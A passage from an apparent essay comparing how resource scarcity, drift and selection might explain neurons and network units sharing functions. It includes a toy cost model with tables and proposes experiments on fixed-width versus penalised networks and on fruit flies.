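The scarcity explanation is especially open to this charge because it can draw on at least five resources. Two functions sharing a circuit can be explained as saving neurons, separate circuits as saving wire, and two circuits for one function as saving time or avoiding interference. Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on which many neurons receive signals. *The spine problem* mentions a review that lists ten broad classes of theory about what spines are for.

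Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, agrees that nobody can refute the general claim that neural codes are optimal, because a defender can always propose another constraint. He adds that historical explanations have the same problem, since everything has some history. He instead asks when natural selection is strong enough to produce an efficient code. Genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies between generations, can overwhelm small advantages, especially in small populations. The strength of selection relative to drift is roughly N<sub>e</sub>s, where s is the difference in fitness and N<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size (the number of breeding individuals, adjusted for factors such as unequal mating).

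Suppose sharing a circuit raises an animal's fitness by one part in 100,000. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, the product of effective population size and fitness advantage (N<sub>e</sub>s) is 0.1, so drift matters more than selection. With an effective size of 10 million, it is 100, and selection dominates. Small efficiency gains should therefore shape brains more in species with large effective populations than in species with small ones, regardless of brain size.

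Several replies to Gould and Lewontin narrow their criticism without rejecting it. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* argues that researchers can use optimality models without assuming that selection is the only important influence on evolution. Godfrey-Smith, in *Three kinds of adaptationism*, separates an empirical claim about how powerful selection is from the view that apparent design is biology's central question and selection is the answer. Someone could likewise think that efficiency is the most interesting question about sharing while accepting that much sharing saves no resources.

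For artificial networks, an engineer writes down the loss before training, so nobody can add a cost afterwards to fit the result. Experimenters can also change the loss and retrain the network, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did when they replaced squared errors with fourth powers. For brains, researchers have to infer the costs, and a result from an artificial network can't show that they inferred them correctly.

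### Limits and prices

Even if scarcity affects both systems, it may affect them differently. Natural selection can give a brain more neurons, but they require more food and make the body heavier. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, can't add units, but using all the available ones usually doesn't increase the loss.

A small model, constructed here as an illustration, shows why this matters. Suppose that each unit serves k functions, and that the system loses e for every pair of functions that share a unit. If each unit has a price c, the total per function is

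c/k + e(k − 1)/2

This is lowest when k = √(2c/e). The total number of functions doesn't appear in the formula, so if each unit uses resources but there is no fixed limit on units, the system responds to new functions by adding units, and each unit serves as many functions as before. If the system has a hard limit of M units, n functions must share them, so k = n/M.

With c = 8 and e = 1, the best arrangement puts four functions on each unit. A system with 400 functions then uses 100 units, the same number as a system limited to 100 units.

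| Situation | Functions per unit, with a price | Functions per unit, with a limit of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 400 functions | 4 (100 units) | 4 |
| 800 functions | 4 (200 units) | 8 |
| 400 functions, units four times as expensive | 8 (50 units) | 4 |
| 400 functions, collisions four times as harmful | 2 (200 units) | 4 |

The two systems look identical at first but respond differently to every change. The model assumes that both keep all their functions, but a system with a hard limit could also drop some functions when collisions become more harmful, as the toy models of superposition do.

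A limit acts like a price that adjusts itself. In the model, one extra unit would reduce the loss by about ek²/2, which is 8 with 400 functions and 32 with 800. Economists call this reduction the shadow price of a unit. In their theory of brain circuits, which concerns patterns of activity rather than numbers of neurons, He and Wu describe a penalty as a fixed price. They describe a Lagrange multiplier, which enforces a limit, as a price that rises until the system obeys the limit. If the limit has slack, meaning that the system uses less than the limit allows, the multiplier falls to zero. Bullinaria's networks with 1,000 units had plenty of slack.

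Recovery from brain damage suggests that the number of neurons is not a tight limit in people either. Children who lose the language areas on one side of the brain can often regain language using the other side. Seoane notes that the new areas form in the corresponding places, so some outline of the missing circuits must already exist there. If every neuron were fully occupied, tissue that takes on a lost function should get worse at its old one. De Wit and Matheson know of hardly any such cases in patient studies. But clinicians may not test for small losses in unrelated abilities, and more sharing might reduce accuracy too little to notice.

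De Wit and Matheson also doubt that spare capacity explains recovery, since neural tissue uses a lot of resources and a brain should not leave it underused. This objection is stronger if a brain has a hard limit on neurons than if it can add more by using more resources. In the second case, a lineage might keep some extra tissue as insurance. Seoane describes a model in which a brain can protect a circuit either with redundant connections or by regenerating it after an injury. Depending on the resources required, one strategy or the other is best, or the ability never evolves.

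### Who pays for what

Brains and networks both face prices and limits, but on different timescales.

| Who pays | For what | Limit or price | Over what time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lineage of animals | Neurons, wiring and the energy to run them | A price in survival and offspring | Many generations |
| A growing animal | Building cells and connections | A price in food, within inherited limits | Early life |
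| An adult animal | Spikes and changes to synapses | A nearly fixed number of neurons, but a price for activity | Milliseconds to years |
| A network in training | Errors, and sometimes large weights or high activity | A fixed width, with units free to use up to it | One training run |
| The engineers | Wider layers, more computation and more memory | A price in money and time | Between one model and the next |

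An adult animal learning a new skill is in much the same position as a network in training, since neither can add many units. Over generations, however, a lineage can change its brain size, much as engineers can change the width of their next model. Comparing evolved brains with networks of fixed width therefore mixes a case where size can change with one where it can't. Suppose a species' brain grew as the species acquired more behaviours, while a fixed-width network became more crowded as it learned more tasks. Both could still follow the same efficiency principle, because the species could use more resources to add neurons, while the network would have to fit more tasks into the units it had.

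### What a test would require

Researchers would first have to specify which resource they expect the system to save. Shi and colleagues argue that a claim about the benefits of superposition needs to name the scarce resource, the measure of performance, the distribution of the features, the decoder and the error the decoder may make. A claim about brains needs equivalents, such as how often and how accurately the animal must perform each function. Specifying these before the experiment prevents researchers from choosing whichever resource fits the result.

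The experiment should then change one budget while the functions stay the same, because cheaper units can also lead a system to take on rare functions that it previously ignored. The predictions need to specify a direction:

- Under a hard limit, fewer units should lead to more sharing among functions that are rarely needed together, and to the loss of functions that are often needed together.
- If each neuron or unit has a price, a higher price should increase the number of functions per unit.
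- More expensive wiring should reduce sharing between distant parts more than sharing between neighbours.

Experiments on artificial networks have already changed width, connections and the number of active units. Shi and colleagues describe one that also examined the effects of sharing dimensions. Small classifiers whose classes shared dimensions were vulnerable to inputs altered to mislead them. When the width equalled the number of classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and all 1,000 attacks failed. They concluded that sharing is enough to cause this vulnerability in such networks, but not that it is always necessary.

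Experimenters could compare the effects of limits and penalties on sharing by training some simulated networks with a fixed width and others with a penalty for each unit they use, then adding tasks. If the illustrative model is right, sharing per unit should increase in the fixed-width networks and stay roughly constant in the others.

The equivalent experiment on brains would have to last for generations. Researchers could breed large populations of fruit flies on poor and rich diets, require both to perform the same behaviours, and count how many of those behaviours each neuron contributes to. If the poor diet makes brain tissue harder to sustain, those flies should evolve fewer neurons with more functions each. Poor diets also affect body size and lifespan, so the experiment would need another group of flies that are equally small for some other reason.

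The principle would fail if sharing repeatedly changed in the opposite direction from the one predicted, or if the same change had opposite effects on a brain and a network under the same kind of constraint, whether a penalty for using resources or a limit on them. A defender could still point to a penalty that the experimenters had overlooked. To meet Gould and Lewontin's objection, the defender would have to use it to predict the result of a new experiment as well as to explain the old one.
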